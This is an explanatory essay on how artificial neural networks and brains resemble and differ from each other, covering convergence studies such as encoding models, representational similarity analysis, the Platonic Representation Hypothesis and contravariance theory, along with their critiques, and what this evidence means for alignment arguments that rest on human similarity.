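# Differences between brains and artificial networks, and what they mean for alignment arguments based on human similarity

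## What is being compared, and why alignment arguments depend on it

AI alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI pursues the goals its makers intended, and that people can live with those goals. Much of the reasoning about it starts from humans, the general intelligence people know best, and assumes that something true of brains also holds for artificial networks, the software behind nearly all current AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces these networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Neuroscience and AI have since diverged. Which of the remaining similarities, and which of the differences, matter to arguments about alignment?

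One argument from human similarity is that AIs can learn kindness because children do. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) want developers to bring up a language model "much like a child". At present a model learns from shuffled text by many authors, and its developers add good behaviour afterwards, which Aydin and colleagues liken to putting lipstick on a pig. They would rewrite all the training text as the experience of a single "I", ordered from simple matters to hard ones, with values mixed in from the start. In one sample passage, a grandfather explains that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the "I" agrees. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that intuitions about children can mislead here, but they defend the comparison on the grounds that humans are the only examples anyone has of aligning a generally intelligent organism.

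The idea is old. Plump (2026) recalls in *Formal Raising* that Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik observes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that parents have always had an alignment problem, since they must produce independent beings who share their values and can also reject them. Shah (2026), in *Raising AI*, calls parenting a proven method for beings whose values nobody can program directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also draws the comparison. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* quotes a line about "analogies to parents raising a child" from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on the character it wants Claude to have.

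### The two parts of an argument from similarity

In the child case, the argument is that children learn kindness from the people who raise them and AIs are like children, so AIs can learn kindness the same way. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it can range from none to strong.

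Resemblances between two things support a conclusion by analogy only if they are relevant to it, however many there are. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable that they should have inhabitants as well. Those resemblances support his conclusion only if they have something to do with life. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the "horizontal" relations in an analogy, which are the similarities between the two things, from the "vertical" relations within each thing, such as a causal link between having a moon and supporting life. Paul Bartha based his account of analogy on the vertical relations. His test requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the feature being inferred. It also requires reason to think that the same kind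 of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

An alignment argument based on human similarity needs a similarity premise, meaning the specific property that people and AIs must share for the argument to work. It also needs a reason why sharing that property leads to the conclusion. "AIs are like children" is not yet a similarity premise, because it leaves out how they are alike.

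Suppose the claimed similarity is that humans and artificial networks both learn from examples of kindness. That may well be true, but the argument then depends on such examples being enough to make children kind, and there is some evidence that they are not. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving families, and that these stories often end with somebody losing a limb. He concludes that human children have innate social instincts, which life experience then acts on. If he is right, the similarity premise has to include those instincts. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument using the Soviet Union, which tried to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man and failed because human nature was not malleable enough.

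Viteri disputes this in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that for a sufficiently capable AI the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware, the network design or the method of adjusting it. One commenter objected that an environment is not training data until somebody specifies how events in it become losses or rewards. The reply was that ordinary text prediction would suffice. That proposal is definite, but it needs an argument that predicting kind words makes a system kind. Shah's version requires less similarity, since he compares only the structure of the relationship and makes no claim about the machine's inner life. He still needs to explain why a method that works on children, such as granting freedom in stages, would give values to something that is not a child.

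### Artificial units and biological neurons

An artificial network consists of a great many copies of one simple part, the unit. A unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products together with a constant b called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function σ:

h = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Say a unit has the inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. A common choice of σ leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output h is 0.7. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 3, the total drops to −0.3 and the output is 0.

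Large networks are worth building because σ is not a straight line. If it were, any number of layers could be replaced by a single weighted sum. McCulloch and Pitts's neuron is the special case in which σ jumps from 0 to 1 once the total crosses a threshold. Language models also use attention, which mixes information from different places in a text in proportions that the network computes afresh each time. Even in these models, almost all the numbers that training adjusts are weights in sums like the one above.

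A biological neuron has branches called dendrites, a cell body, and an output fibre called the axon. Other neurons connect to it at junctions called synapses, most of them on the dendrites. When a signal reaches a synapse, the sending cell usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. A stronger synapse changes the voltage more. These changes spread towards the cell body, and if the voltage near there passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels along the axon to the next synapses.

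The arriving signals correspond to the inputs xᵢ and the synaptic strengths to the weights. The cell body adds the signals, and the threshold acts as σ. The equation outputs a single number, so it leaves out the timing of spikes. It also leaves out the processing that dendrites can do before signals reach the cell body, glial cells (the brain's other main family of cells), and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond or learn.

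### Representation and learning

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes something. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe the study of representation as the study of how a mechanism encodes information about its environment. In a network, the representation of a face might be a list of a few thousand numbers, each the output of one unit. In a brain, it might be the firing rates of a population of neurons. Researchers can't match the two lists entry by entry, because individual units have no counterparts in the cortex, but they can ask whether faces that produce similar patterns in one system also do so in the other. Convergence is the claim that different capable systems come to have similar representations.

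A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes the strengths of connections. For artificial networks it is nearly always some form of gradient descent. The programmers define a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. The computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the unit above should have output 1 instead of 0.7, and the loss is the squared error, one step of size 0.05 moves the output for the same inputs to about 0.89. Experience also changes synapses in brains, but neuroscientists disagree about how closely, if at all, the brain's learning rules resemble gradient descent.

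Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. According to Aydin and colleagues, the model acquires most of its patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values the text carries. The pretrained model can continue a text in the manner of almost any author in its training data. Researchers call the characters a model can simulate this way personas.

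Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It combines further imitation, using examples of good answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training adjusts its weights to favor whatever scores well. Gopnik gives the example of a program that learns an Atari game by maximizing its points. For an assistant, the score may come from human ratings or from a model that predicts them. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in both the imitation and the reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

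The grandfather in Aydin and colleagues' proposal is part of the pretraining text, and the model learns to predict both his lines and those of the "I" who answers him. A child in the same conversation would also have innate drives, signals that act as an animal's reward function by making some things rewarding or unpleasant. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) draws a safety lesson from how these drives work in biological brains, where a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

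### Three levels of description

A brain and an artificial network can be alike at one level of description and different at another. In 1982, David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, gave the standard three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

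Marr's own illustration, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces, was a cash register. At the top is the theory of addition, in the middle the rule of adding the last digits first and carrying, and at the bottom wires and transistors. A course page from UMass Boston (2020) compares three devices for adding:

| | Brain | Calculator | Abacus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | addition | addition | addition |
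| By what steps | handling Arabic numerals | handling binary code | moving beads that stand for decimal places |
| In what parts | blood, neurons and electricity | metal, plastic and electricity | wood and metal |

A calculator and an abacus can compute the same thing with different steps and parts. Similarly, in the Open Encyclopedia's example, a system that picks the option with the highest expected value might calculate and compare the values, follow a rule of thumb, or sample a few possible outcomes and average them.

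Brains and networks clearly differ in the bottom row, since neurons are not silicon chips. Convergence would show up in the middle row, and a difference in learning rules belongs there too. Dendrites could go in either row, because they might be just another way of doing the addition, which would put them in the bottom row, or they might change the steps, which would put them in the middle. With motives, the difference may lie in the top row. The Open Encyclopedia puts a network's objective there, such as maximizing a reward, and by the same reasoning a brain's innate drives belong there too. The objection that a language model has no dendrites is therefore quite different from the objection that it has never been hungry, and a reply to one may not answer the other.

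Two systems that match at the top level may match only over the range that anyone has checked. An eight-digit calculator and a long abacus agree on every grocery bill but give different results for 99,999,999 + 1, because the sum has too many digits for the calculator. This matters for alignment because people often worry about unusual cases. Some philosophers of science also object to treating the levels as independent. They regard the levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism. If so, nobody can dismiss a difference in the parts without checking how it affects the higher levels.

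### Five arguments that rest on likeness or difference

According to the argument from shared concepts, the world falls into natural categories that any capable learner will find, so AIs will understand notions such as "person" or "harm" much as people do. The argument from value learning in a lifetime is that people develop their adult values from innate drives and experience, so training could build good values in an AI. The argument from human text is that a model picks up human traits from the writing it learns to predict. Anthropic allows in Claude's constitution that Claude may be humanlike in many ways for this sort of reason, but insists that it is not a human. According to the argument from evolution, natural selection is like a training process, and it produced humans who want things other than spreading their genes, with contraception as the usual example, so AIs can be expected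 to depart from their training goals in a similar way. The argument from alien motives starts from the differences between AIs and humans, and *Niceness is unnatural* concludes that a very dissimilar mind will probably end up "quite far from what humans would recognize as 'niceness'".

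## The case that networks and brains arrive at similar representations

The argument from shared concepts would be stronger if artificial networks and brains represented simpler things in similar ways, such as a photograph of a chair or the next word of a story. Many neuroscientists and AI researchers think they do. Engineers trained the networks to label pictures or predict text, not to match brain activity, but when researchers later compared the networks' activity with recordings from the brains of monkeys and people, they found similarities.

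### How to compare a network with a brain

One way to compare a network with a brain is an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the network's internal activity. Suppose researchers show the same 1,000 pictures to a monkey and to a network. For one recording site in the monkey's brain, they use 800 of the pictures to find the weighted sum of the network's unit activity that best matches the site's responses. They then use the same weights to predict the site's responses to the other 200 pictures, and check how closely the predictions match the recordings. They repeat this for every site and report the average match. The held-back pictures are essential because a regression with enough units can fit almost any responses used to choose its weights.

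Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score. A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and the equipment adds noise of its own. The highest score possible given this noise is the noise ceiling, which researchers estimate by showing pictures repeatedly. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, give the formula for the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs:

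ceiling = S² / (S² + N)

Here S² is how much the true response varies from picture to picture, and N is the noise that remains after averaging over repeats. Both are expressed as multiples of the noise in a single showing. If every picture appears three times, N is 1/3. With an S² of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1/3), or 0.6. A model that explains 36% of the variance in the recordings therefore explains 60% of the variance that any model could explain.

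The other main method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights, because it compares distances. Take photographs of a white cat, a brown dog and a white truck. For each pair, the researchers calculate how different the two patterns of activity are in the brain, and they do the same in the network. These distances are invented:

| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
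| cat and dog | 0.2 | 10 | 30 |
| cat and truck | 0.9 | 40 | 5 |
| dog and truck | 0.8 | 35 | 33 |

The next step is to check whether the network ranks the pairs in the same order as the brain. Network A does, so its rank correlation with the brain is 1, even though its numbers are on a different scale. Network B seems to sort by colour and puts the two white things closest together. From the top row down, the brain's ranks are 1, 3 and 2, and network B's are 2, 1 and 3. The squared differences sum to 6, and the standard formula for three items gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 6)/24 = −0.5.

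With only three pairs, a match means little, since a random order would agree with the brain's one time in six. Real studies use far more pictures, and 872 pictures make 379,756 pairs. The method compares only distances, so it also works across species and instruments. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 computer models with scans of people and electrode recordings from monkeys, both taken from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a brain area important for recognizing objects. The models that recognized objects better also grouped the pictures by category in a way more similar to IT.

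Papers in this field often call such a resemblance "alignment". It has nothing to do with whether an AI pursues the right goals.

### Early results on vision and language

Much of the later work builds on *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The researchers recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques while the monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, many at odd angles and all against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then ran thousands of small networks on the same images. The better a network was at sorting the objects, the better it predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons. This correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks the team had optimized for sorting objects, without using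 brain data.

Next they built a larger network, using different objects and backgrounds. Its last layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer before it best matched V4, which supplies most of IT's input, and predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance there.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether any system that gets the categories right would predict the neural responses equally well. They used a hypothetical model that contained only the correct category of every image. It predicted IT less well than the network did, and V4 hardly at all. The resemblance therefore went beyond Marr's top level, in that the network's intermediate steps looked something like the monkey's.

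In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the method to human language. They tested 43 language models against three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best model, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on two of the sets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to five-minute stories.

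The 100% figure is easy to misread because it is relative to low ceilings. For the two sets of recordings that GPT-2 predicted best, the highest possible correlations were 0.32 and 0.17. The squares of these correlations are about 0.10 and 0.03, so a perfect score meant explaining about 10% and 3% of the variance, with the rest treated as noise.

The pattern across models may be more informative than the record score. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on the other language tasks the team tried showed no such link. But untrained networks with random weights also scored well above chance, so some of the resemblance must come from the design of the networks or from the regression on top of them.

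If next-word prediction matters this much, people should do it too. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) asked 50 people to guess every word of a 30-minute podcast from the words before it. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words that people predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79), and people's most common guess matched GPT-2's top guess about half the time.

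Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast without being told to guess anything. The researchers could use numbers representing a word's meaning to predict, better than chance, the patients' brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed wrong, brain activity before the word fitted the wrong guess, and activity afterwards fitted the word they had heard. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that brains and language models both predict the next word, register how unexpected it was when it comes, and represent words according to context, but that their internal mechanisms are not the same.

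The follow-up paper *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* found that the order of layers in GPT-2 and in Llama 2, a later model from Meta, corresponded to the order of activity over time in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that such different systems end up alike because they share the same world. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph of a lemon and a sentence about a lemon are likewise traces of the same reality, and a network that models either one well enough has to recover some of the structure they share.

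Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so the options narrow as a network learns to do more. Second, large networks can represent more functions than small ones, so they are more likely to find a solution close to the best one, if one exists. Third, deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions when many would fit the data. Without that tendency, a very large network might learn a needlessly complicated solution that other networks don't share.

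They also prove convergence in an idealized case. Consider a network that learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't. Huh and colleagues show that in its best possible representation, the similarity of two things a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Say lemons appear in 1% of scenes, yellow in 10%, and both in 0.8%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes, so the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. If words and pictures each correspond one to one with events in the world, a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text are exposed to the same frequencies, and both arrive at 2.1. Huh and colleagues partly checked this on real data by working out which colours occur together in images and which occur together in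 text. In both cases, they recovered roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The one-to-one condition is hard to meet. No photograph shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means, and a description of a total eclipse leaves out most of what it is like to see one. Huh and colleagues accept that networks with different information can't converge completely. This is an awkward gap for alignment, because "freedom", "consent" and "harm" are harder to photograph than physical objects.

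"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" drew its main evidence from networks alone. It compared 78 vision models by finding each picture's nearest neighbours, the few pictures that a network treats as most similar to it, and counting how many of them two networks had in common. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. A second test gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Longer captions raised the agreement further, as the hypothesis predicts.

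The agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

They conjecture that brains converge with networks because both face the same problem of extracting the structure in images, text and sound. They cite work by Yamins and others but did not measure any brains themselves. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns this conjecture into a prediction. If brain activity also reflects the same reality, whatever moves networks towards the shared representation, such as greater size, should also make them more like brains.

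Huh and colleagues mention another possible reason for the resemblance, unrelated to the reality being represented. AI researchers often set out to copy human performance, and they keep the designs that suit the available chips. Networks could then converge on something humanlike even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### A correction to the measurements

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. For measures that compare the overall arrangement of the pictures, the score of two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of pictures. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare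 every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for this, they shuffle the pictures, so that one network's response to the cat is paired with the other's response to the truck. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is spurious, so they repeat the shuffle many times and count only similarity above that level. After this correction, the trend towards convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Nearest neighbours still matched, even between vision and language models, but the exact distances to those neighbours did not. For example, two networks might both place the cat closest to the dog, but at different distances.

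Gröger and colleagues call the remaining claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds the link between performance and similarity only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Huh and colleagues used that measure for their early result on captions, so the result holds up fairly well. Chance agreement on the measure is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n pictures, which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001. But the claim that networks agree about which things are most similar to each other is much weaker than the claim that they converge on one model of reality.

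### Are the features that networks share also the brain's?

Two networks could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to brains, so Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the features that many networks share are the same ones that networks share with people. They split each network's activity into dimensions, which are independent directions in which its responses vary from picture to picture, and gave more than 200,000 dimensions two scores. The universality score measures how well other networks' activity predicts the dimension, and the brain score measures how well brain scans predict it. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from network activity. The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset and covered eight people looking at the same 872 photographs.

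They compared 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different designs, and nine with the same design but different training tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. Results were similar in each set. Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the brain scans. A small group scored high on both. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.61 and 0.68. Some of this correlation arises because shared dimensions also tend to be the ones along which a network's responses vary most. Adjusting for this lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40.

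The shared dimensions in the later layers reflected meaning. They grouped the photographs into people, animals, food and sports, and agreed to some extent with human-written captions (a correlation of 0.37). The least shared dimensions did not agree with the captions at all. Untrained networks with random weights also had dimensions in common, but these reflected features such as gradual changes in brightness and had much lower brain scores.

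Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten most universal dimensions of each network and repeated the standard representational similarity analysis. The match with the brain did not get worse, and in the trained networks it improved slightly. The same was true when they kept only five dimensions.

This could mean that a handful of features makes up most of what networks and human vision have in common, or that the analysis barely detects anything else. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) gives some support to the second reading. It reports that human visual cortex spreads information about natural scenes over thousands of dimensions, which different people share, and that methods limited to the strongest few dimensions miss most of this information. Ten dimensions may therefore be enough for a good score but far too few to describe what a person sees.

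*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a larger survey, is consistent with Chen and Bonner's findings on which features converge. The dimensions that recurred across 162 vision models were the easiest for people to interpret, and they mostly concerned kinds of object. They predicted activity in macaque IT and people's similarity judgments better than dimensions specific to one model did. But the model-specific dimensions, which concerned lower-level visual properties, contributed just as much to how each model arranged the images. Models trained on a set of narrower visual tasks had much less in common with the other models.

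On the Platonic view, better networks should also be more brainlike. Yu and colleagues tested this with vision models and the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each model, they measured its accuracy at classifying photographs, its similarity to the most accurate model, and how well an encoding model based on it predicted the dataset's brain scans. The three measures were positively correlated across models. In brain areas that respond to bodies, the typical model reached about 60% of the noise ceiling.

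Yu and colleagues also looked for a property of the representations that would account for this, and found one in local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a picture's near neighbours spread out. It is lower if the neighbours lie roughly on a sheet than if they fill a cloud. Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate and more similar to both the best model and the brain. Larger networks and those trained on larger datasets tended to have a lower local dimension. Dimension measured over all the pictures at once was a much poorer predictor. This fits with Gröger and colleagues' finding that the convergence is local, though Yu and colleagues say they can't yet explain why local dimension matters.

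When Yu and colleagues compared 51 models of four types, the correlations weakened but held. Models of the same type resembled each other considerably more than models of different types did. Design therefore mattered quite a lot in these results, whereas a strong version of the hypothesis implies that it should matter little among good networks.

The most recent test gave mixed results. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It gave them recordings of six people watching three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and rated each network by how well its activity predicted standard EEG measurements, such as the power in each frequency band. Within each family, the networks that scored higher had representations more similar to those of networks from other families,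 both in nearest neighbours and in overall arrangement. Networks with more parameters did not consistently show greater similarity.

Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG networks with vision models that processed the video and language models that processed descriptions of the scenes. Better EEG networks were more like the language models in the overall arrangement of their representations. The link with vision models was weaker and inconsistent, and comparing nearest neighbours showed no consistent link with either kind of model. This is nearly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found, since the trend appeared only in the global measure, not the local one.

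In one comparison between a family of EEG networks and a vision model, similarity seemed to increase with the size of the EEG network. Waehner and colleagues then shifted one recording in time so that it no longer lined up with the other, and similarity still increased with size by about as much. The increase was mostly due to both signals changing smoothly over time.

Six viewers, 14 networks and one television series are a small sample. The brain also has a different role here, because an EEG network is an artificial network that takes brain activity as its input, as a vision model takes photographs. Agreement among EEG networks could therefore come from the structure of the recordings. It is weaker evidence that brains and artificial networks process the world alike than a direct comparison of the kind Yu and colleagues made.

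### Do hard tasks leave only one good solution?

Some researchers think convergence is almost a mathematical necessity. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who worked on the macaque experiment, proposed the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well, so the more alike any two good solutions must be. For example, there are many ways to tell a black square from a white one, but there may be very few ways to recognize a chair from any angle and in any light, even when it is half hidden behind a table.

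*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this into theorems about pairs of networks. Two layers, one from each network, are weakly aligned if each unit in one can be reproduced by a weighted sum of the units in the other. Researchers use encoding models to find this kind of match. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond, apart from order and scale. The first theorem is that, for a hard enough task, if two neighbouring layers are weakly aligned across the networks, the earlier one must also be strongly aligned.

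This happens because each unit applies a fixed function σ to its total. Suppose network A has two units whose totals are u and v, and network B has two whose totals are u + v and u − v. The layers are weakly aligned, since weighted sums turn one pair into the other. If σ replaces negative totals with zero, A's outputs bend where u = 0 and where v = 0, while B's bend where u + v = 0 and where u = v. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which cannot move the bends. The next layers can therefore be weakly aligned only if the bends coincide, which means the units must have matched from the start.

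This applies only to units whose bend matters for the task. Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty, for a given layer, as the smallest number of such units that can solve it. If a task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80 of them must have a counterpart in the other network.

The second theorem explains the weak alignment itself. If two networks match at their final layer, and neither contains redundant units, then the layer before must match too, and so on back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Intuitively, an early difference would grow at each nonlinear step until the networks could no longer produce the same outputs. Exceptions require such exact coincidences among the weights that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing one. Other versions of the theorems cover networks that match only approximately, as real ones do.

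Some experimental results they review fit this picture. When networks are trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, their representations become less similar each time the activation function σ is applied and more similar again at the next weighted sum. In networks with feedback loops, harder tasks make the activity more similar across training runs but the weights more different.

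The theory also complicates the evidence from representational similarity analysis. If one network has three copies of a unit and another has only one, the distances between their responses to pictures can differ even though the networks compute the same things. Two closely matched networks can therefore get a low similarity score. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the field stop looking for the right measure, arguing that hard tasks force a match even on the strict measures. That seems premature, since Gröger and colleagues' correction can make a reported trend disappear.

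The conclusion applies to brains only if several assumptions hold. Brains and networks must be minimal, meaning they have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favoured this because it saves energy, but nobody has established it. Learning must also not steer either system towards the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason why it would, but leave the question for future work. A less obvious assumption is that the brain can be treated as an artificial network, because the theorems are about two artificial networks made of weighted sums and a fixed σ. If neurons do much more than this, the proof as it stands doesn't cover them.

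The two systems must also be solving the same task. This requirement distinguishes Yamins and Nayebi's theory from the Platonic hypothesis, for which Huh and colleagues compare networks that do different tasks in the same world and find much lower resemblance. People and vision models plainly share the task of recognizing objects, and Goldstein and colleagues' results suggest that people and language models share the task of predicting words. But people also have to find food, keep warm and be liked, and a text predictor doesn't. If a language model represents those things as people do, it will be because text contains enough of their structure.

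## Where the match between networks and brains fails

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from encoding models, which use a network's activity to predict recordings from a brain. If the predictions are good, the network and the brain probably have something in common, but they can still work quite differently. Neuroscientists disagree about how often that happens.

### What a good prediction can show

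In *On Logical Inferences over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin translated published claims about brain models into formal logic and argued that the field often relies on a fallacy called affirming the consequent. If a network works like the brain, its activity will correlate with the brain's, so researchers who find a correlation conclude that the network works like the brain. But a network that works differently could also correlate with the brain, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz clock can agree all day although their mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

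Modellers can reply that most scientific reasoning works this way. An observation rarely proves a theory, but it can make the theory more likely, by an amount that depends on how often the observation would occur if the theory were false. Suppose a network has a 50% chance of working like the brain, and that networks that do work like the brain predict its activity well 90% of the time. If other networks predict it well only 10% of the time, a good score raises the probability that the network works like the brain from 50% to 90%. If other networks predict it well 80% of the time, a good score raises that probability only to 53%.

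The evidence looks more like the second case. Storrs and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), found that networks of many designs predicted responses in that region well once they were trained and had a regression fitted on top. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports hundreds of distinct models that predict visual responses equally well.

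Even models that process only text can predict activity in visual cortex, which some researchers took as a sign that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* tested the idea by comparing vision models, language models and combinations of the two on recordings from four people and six macaques, who all saw the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of scores in macaques, which have no language, was much the same as in people.

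The regression can also predict a brain region's activity well from network units that don't share the region's preferences. Vision networks contain units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, and the human brain has regions with similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks* found that an encoding model could predict these regions without the network's matching units, and did not predict them well enough from those units alone.

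Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues broadened the criticism in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). The usual tests use large collections of photographs in which many properties vary together. If most of the planes appear against the sky, a network that detects blue backgrounds will predict the responses of neurons that detect planes. Psychologists avoid this problem by changing one property at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argued that networks accounted for almost none of the findings from such experiments. In the best-known failure, people see a cat when shown a cat's outline filled with the texture of elephant skin, whereas the standard networks of the time tended to classify it as an elephant.

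Tal Golan and colleagues, who use networks as brain models, replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (2023) that such networks are a language in which researchers can state many rival theories of the brain. On this view, the elephant-skin cat is evidence against the networks that fail on it and a reason to build others. Researchers have since done so to some extent. Lu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a sequence of images modelled on the development of children's vision, and these networks relied on shape. But if no failure counts against networks in general, one network's success doesn't count in favour of them all either, and researchers have to show separately that each network is brainlike.

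Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who also signed that reply, accepts that ordinary photographs can't show which model works as people do. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), he points out that people and models all classify normal handwritten digits almost perfectly. His group therefore designs "controversial" images, such as a digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and asks people what they see.

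Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, applied a similar test to neurons. They started with encoding models that predicted responses to natural images about equally well, used each model to create images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to a chosen firing rate, and recorded the neuron's response. One of the networks had gone through adversarial training, in which developers alter images slightly in the way most likely to cause errors and train the network to give the right answer anyway. Images made with that network controlled the neurons far better than images made with the standard one. When the researchers made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.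 *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also found the brainlike pattern in networks made robust to small image changes, but not in standard ones.

These experiments answer much of Guest and Martin's objection in practice, because a network that works differently from the brain is much less likely to pass them. They also mean that many older results are weaker evidence than they seemed, because those results rest on prediction scores for natural images.

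Even if a network and a brain represent things in the same way, they may have learned to do so differently. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues searched brain activity for counterparts of the correction signals that backpropagation sends backwards through a network during training. The order and location of these signals in the brain didn't fit what a biologically plausible version of backpropagation would produce. They conclude that deep networks and brains may share content but probably learn it by fundamentally different mechanisms.

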